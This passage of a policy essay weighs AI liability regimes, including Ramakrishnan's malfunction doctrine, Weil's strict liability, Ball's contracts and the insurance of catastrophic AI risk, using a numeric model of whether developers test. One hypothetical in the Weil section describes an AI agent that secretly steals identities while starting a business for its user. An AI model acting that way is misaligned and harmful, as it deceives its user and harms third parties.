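The developer tests if the chance of being held liable is above 35%. Strict liability raises that chance well above 35%, so a developer that can pay the damages would test. A developer that can pay only $150 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from not testing is $15 million (10% × $150 million). It would not buy a $300 million repair even if it found the hazard, so a test would only add $5 million to its costs. In this example, strict liability leads a developer to test only if it has more than $350 million to lose.

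The model leaves out the developer's reputation. Suppose an accident would also drive away customers worth $200 million. The expected cost of not testing then rises by $20 million, and even a developer that expects to be liable 20% of the time will test. But if the developer must announce any hazard it finds, and the announcement would drive away the same customers, the expected cost of testing also rises by $20 million. A duty to disclose hazards can therefore discourage testing unless there is also a duty to look for them.

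Lawyers can also use a developer's test records against it in court, which can discourage testing. Suppose a developer expects to be liable 40% of the time, and would test because testing has an expected cost of $35 million and not testing $40 million. If lawyers could use ambiguous results against it in other cases, at an expected cost of $10 million, the cost of testing would rise to $45 million and the developer would not test.

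Finally, strict liability still requires victims to prove what caused their injury, which they may be unable to do. If they could do so only a quarter of the time, not testing would cost the developer $25 million even under strict liability, and it would again prefer not to test. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can influence these odds. If it runs a model on its own servers, its logs may contain evidence that a criminal used the model for a cyber attack. If it publishes the weights instead, victims may never find out which model the criminal used, so publishing can reduce the developer's legal risk even though it is the more dangerous form of release.

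### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan's proposal for the courts would make it harder for developers to escape liability by knowing little. In a negligence case, the claimant normally needs evidence of what the developer did wrong before a judge will let a jury decide. Under his malfunction doctrine, the claimant would only need to show that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way. The jury could then find for the claimant without further evidence of carelessness, though it would not have to.

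Courts already reason like this about some accidents. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who could not say how it happened. The judges ruled that barrels do not normally fall from windows unless somebody has been careless, so the warehouse owner had to explain the accident. Many American states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

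Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as stealing. It could also ask whether the model violated a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would meet both definitions.

The doctrine would help claimants who cannot find an expert to explain what the developer should have done. Many independent evaluators used to work for the frontier developers and may therefore be reluctant to testify. The doctrine would also make good test records more valuable to a developer, which would need them to persuade the jury that it had been careful. In the model, the developer would test if the doctrine raised the chance of liability from 20% to 50%.

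One objection is that claimants who do not have to prove carelessness will not search a company's files for evidence of it, so the public will learn less. Ramakrishnan answers that proof of bad conduct still increases the damages. For example, several families suing OpenAI over suicides allege that it compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week. OpenAI says its testing was thorough.

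The doctrine would do less about harms that do not look like malfunctions. If a chatbot makes thousands of teenagers slightly more depressed, a lawyer may have no single conversation to show a jury.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks negligence is too narrow a test for AI. If a driver runs over a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil expects courts to ask AI developers similarly narrow questions about whether they followed established safety practices. A developer could follow them all and still release a dangerous model, because nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably safe.

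Weil therefore wants strict liability for some AI harms, the same rule that applies to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. He helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would apply it in limited cases. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. If neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended or could have foreseen this, the developer would be liable, however careful it had been. Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, the developer could still try to convince a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

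Weil argues that strict liability works even when experts disagree about the risk. Legislators need some agreement on how large the danger is and how much to spend on reducing it before they can write detailed safety rules. Under strict liability they can leave those questions open, because developers pay for whatever harm occurs, and a developer that is right to think its model safe will pay little.

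The model partly supports this. Under strict liability, a developer that can pay damages in full will test if it thinks the chance of the hazard is above about 0.7%, so a sceptic who puts it at 1% and a pessimist who puts it at 20% will both test. But a developer that is wrongly sure the chance is 0.1% will not test, and victims may be compensated only after a disaster that a test would have prevented. Liability also gives developers no reason to run a particular test for a hazard that nobody has thought of, although it may encourage them to spend more on open-ended searches.

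Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's account of negligence. He argues that a court can find the decision to release a model careless in itself if the remaining risk is too great. He cites a British judge who said in 1951 that nobody should play cricket on a ground where the game inevitably puts other people at substantial risk. The cricket club won that case because the risk was very small. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers may avoid this defence because it would sound like a confession. As a result, courts have not yet had to choose between his view and Weil's.

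Another objection to strict liability is that a developer pays for all the harm while other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million, bring its users another $900 million in benefits and cause $300 million of harm. Releasing it would leave society $700 million better off, but a strictly liable developer would lose $200 million and so would not release it. Weil replies that developers can raise their prices if the benefits are real. This works when customers pay for the model, but not when a company gives it away.

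### Ball's case against expanding liability

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, fears that lawsuits will do to software what they have done to other industries. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that many innovative technologies, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media, have had some protection from lawsuits. American software developers have mostly escaped liability so far, partly by disclaiming it in their terms of service.

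The examples show that governments have often considered lawsuits a serious enough obstacle to remove. But the protection did not necessarily cause the innovation, since legislators may protect the technologies that already look most promising.

Ball does not defend the present situation, in which he thinks judges could expand liability at any time. He suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and each business customer. A developer might offer generous terms to a florist and stricter ones to a hospital. To reach such terms, the developer would have to reveal something about its model's reliability, which would give it a reason to measure that reliability. A reader of the essay objected that contracts do not settle what an AI company owes an injured bystander who never signed one. Ball would include terms to compensate bystanders, but bystanders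 would have no say in those terms.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government authorises. A developer that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. This protection would be a weak reason to volunteer if courts rarely held developers liable anyway, so the scheme depends partly on the threat of liability that it aims to limit.

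Ball accepts that his contracts would not cover catastrophes. He also thinks liability does little to prevent them, because the potential losses are so extreme that managers tend to avoid thinking about them.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Bankruptcy weakens liability where the stakes are highest. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three sets of precautions. The table adds the cost of each set to the expected harm or payment, in millions of dollars:

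| Precautions | Their cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to a strictly liable developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive precautions are best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic ones. Because it can lose no more than $5 billion, its expected payment with basic precautions is only $50 million (1% of $5 billion).

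Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better here, because a developer can escape liability by being careful. If the advanced precautions were enough to satisfy a court, the developer would pay $50 million for them instead of facing a total cost of $60 million. But if a court required the comprehensive precautions, no developer would spend $200 million to avoid an expected payment of $50 million, so negligence reduces the problem of bankruptcy without solving it.

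Liability can make a developer more reckless after a disaster. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing ruinous claims may gamble on an even riskier model, since success could save it and failure would cost it little more.

Weil's answer, in the earlier essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, is for courts to award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could easily have caused a catastrophe. If there were 40 such near misses for every $200 billion catastrophe, damages of $5 billion for each would cover the whole amount. If there were only ten, damages of the same size would cover a quarter of it.

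This would require a court to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that has not happened, and often nobody knows either. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, which are among the best sources of information about unfamiliar dangers. Weil accepts that governments may need to approve models in advance if warnings turn out to be rare.

### Protected records, compulsory tests and immunity

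Legislators could stop claimants from using honest safety research as evidence. In 2005, the US Congress gave similar protection to reports that hospitals prepare for approved patient safety organisations. A hospital can discuss its mistakes in such a report without having to give it to a patient's lawyer, though the lawyer can still obtain the patient's medical records.

An AI company could abuse this protection by labelling every embarrassing document as safety research. Injured people would then lose evidence they need, such as the internal documents that persuaded the jury in the case against Meta and Google. Protecting only the analysis, and not the logs or test results, would reduce this danger. But the developer in the model's first row would still avoid testing, because it would have to pay for the repair whether or not its records were protected.

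A government can instead make testing compulsory, as Ramakrishnan recommends. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that such regulation might be premature and that governments should build on tort law. He changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging. He wants developers to have a legal duty to investigate, and independent people to have the power to check that they do it well.

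Illinois took a step in this direction when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits start in 2028 for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of this size would not change the decision in the model, where the developer saves $15 million by not testing. They may still matter to a company that does not want to be known for breaking safety laws.

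A company that passes the compulsory tests may also stop looking for hazards the tests do not cover. Ramakrishnan therefore considers extra damages for a developer that harms someone without having taken reasonable steps to discover the harm. In the model's first row, the developer would test if it expected to pay more than $1,750 million, instead of $1,000 million, whenever it lost. Ramakrishnan also considers making directors personally liable after some catastrophes if the company had hired no independent investigators. Directors could not pay for a catastrophe either, but the risk of losing their own fortunes might keep them attentive to hazards.

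Lawmakers could encourage disclosure by granting immunity to developers that publish reports, rather than penalizing those that don't. Illinois considered this in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. The bill would have shielded a developer from liability for a "critical harm" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a report on the model. A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a person.

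The bill would have rewarded some kinds of ignorance. A developer that found a serious hazard and released its model anyway would have been reckless and lost its immunity, while one that carelessly missed the same hazard could have kept it. The developer would have had to describe its tests for reasonably foreseeable critical harms, but in a protocol that it wrote itself and could partly redact. The threshold was also odd, since a company could have been liable for injuring 99 people but immune for injuring 100.

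*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Weil called it "pretty indefensible". OpenAI's Chris Lehane later said the company had never supported the liability shield and that its blanket support for the bill had been an oversight, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The senators never voted on SB 3444. It went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and the state adopted the law with audits instead.

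Ball's proposal avoids the bill's worst fault, because outsiders would check whether a developer had earned its protection. But developers could choose among competing inspectors and might prefer the least demanding, so Ball would have the government supervise the inspectors.

### Beck on the limits of insurance

An insurer might investigate risks that a developer will not, since it loses money if it misjudges them. Beck argued that industrial society had made its dangers manageable by calculating and insuring them, and that the risk society begins where private insurance ends. If engineers call a nuclear power station safe but no private insurer will cover the full damage from an accident, their refusal to insure it shows that the danger cannot be calculated.

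The sociologists Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle objected in 2004 that insurers often cover risks they cannot calculate. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers tens of billions of dollars, and nobody could calculate the probability of another attack. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism, but others soon sold separate policies at high prices. In 2002 Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised that the government would pay much of any very large loss.

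The case weakens Beck's claim but does not refute it. Insurers acted on judgement instead of statistics, as Knight said business people must, but they needed the government to cover the extreme losses. Insurers may also refuse a risk they can calculate if one event could bankrupt them. A refusal is therefore a reason to ask what worries the insurer, but it does not prove that nobody can know the risk.

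### Insurers retreat from AI, and some sell cover

Most insurance policies do not mention AI, so it is often unclear whether they cover its mistakes. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harms from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to injuries and damage from a company's products and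 completed work. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

Insurers may not use every exclusion available to them. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, one of the companies that asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, said it had no immediate plans to do so. In October 2026, the broker Marsh objected that such exclusions would be a step backward and said it would advise clients to look for other insurers.

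AI Central gives a reason for the retreat that does not depend on ignorance. An Aon executive thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims at once from a fault in a widely used model. An insurer of 10,000 separate warehouses can expect about 20 fires a year, which cost €100 million at €5 million each. If 10,000 businesses instead rely on one model that has a disastrous fault once in 500 years, the average is still 20 claims a year, but when the fault occurs, all 10,000 claims arrive together and cost €50 billion.

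Some other insurers, including CFC, now state explicitly that certain policies cover AI, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Munich Re sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models. The largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said of such cover in the *Wall Street Journal* that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates.

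### Whether insurers make developers look

Some insurers already investigate. Armilla tests AI models before it covers them and may refuse to cover uses such as medical diagnosis, according to ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?* In the liability model, insurance can also solve a problem that strict liability could not. If the law required the developer with only $150 million to insure the full $1,000 million, an insurer would have to charge about $100 million to cover an untested AI model. If the insurer paid for the test and any repair itself, it could offer the same cover for about $35 million, before its own costs and profit.

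Insurance encourages developers to investigate only if the insurer can tell whether a model has been tested properly. If the insurer charges every developer the same price, a developer saves nothing on its premium by testing and no longer fears the cost of an accident. Economists call this loss of caution "moral hazard".

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares this effect with insurers' efforts to reduce harm, such as inspecting customers and paying for safety research. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but reports critics' examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, accepted box-ticking, or encouraged customers to hide information. He expects insurers to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish a company for ordinary faults in its products. He proposes requiring a few large developers to carry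 catastrophe insurance, preferably from one specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned.

Insurance can also give developers a new reason not to put safety findings in writing. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes use an internal safety report to deny directors cover for their personal liability. Sacks meant this to strengthen a voluntary agreement on safety, but directors who expect insurers to do this may prefer that nobody writes the report.

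### The nuclear model

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for insuring a possible catastrophe. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act combined strict liability for operators with private and public insurance, and made the federal government the backstop, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). It also capped the total that operators would have to pay for an accident, originally at $560 million, of which private insurers covered $60 million. By 2024 the cap was about $16 billion, most of which the industry would raise after an accident by charging the owner of every reactor.

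Weil rejects a liability cap for AI because he thinks caps make sense for ensuring that victims receive some money, but not for preventing catastrophes. The model supports this view, because a $150 million cap would have the same effect on a rich developer as being unable to pay more, and the developer would not test. The nuclear industry has strict safety rules to make up for this effect. Weil doubts that anyone could write equally reliable rules for AI, since engineers know how to make a reactor safe but not a frontier model.

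Sharing the losses could still encourage developers to inspect one another. Suppose five developers agree to split the cost of any accident equally. The developer whose model has the hazard would expect to pay only $20 million if it did not test, so it would not spend $35 million on testing and repair. But the other four would together expect to pay $80 million, so they would gain by making it test, even if they paid the whole $35 million themselves.

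Developers who jointly owned an insurer would need the power to demand tests from one another, and would have to see enough of a rival's work to know which tests to ask for. Nuclear operators can share safety information fairly easily because they rarely compete for the same customers. AI developers do compete, and McCandlish has already defended Anthropic's redactions partly by arguing that rivals could learn from the details. A joint insurer would therefore need its own inspectors, who could order a test without telling the other owners the results.
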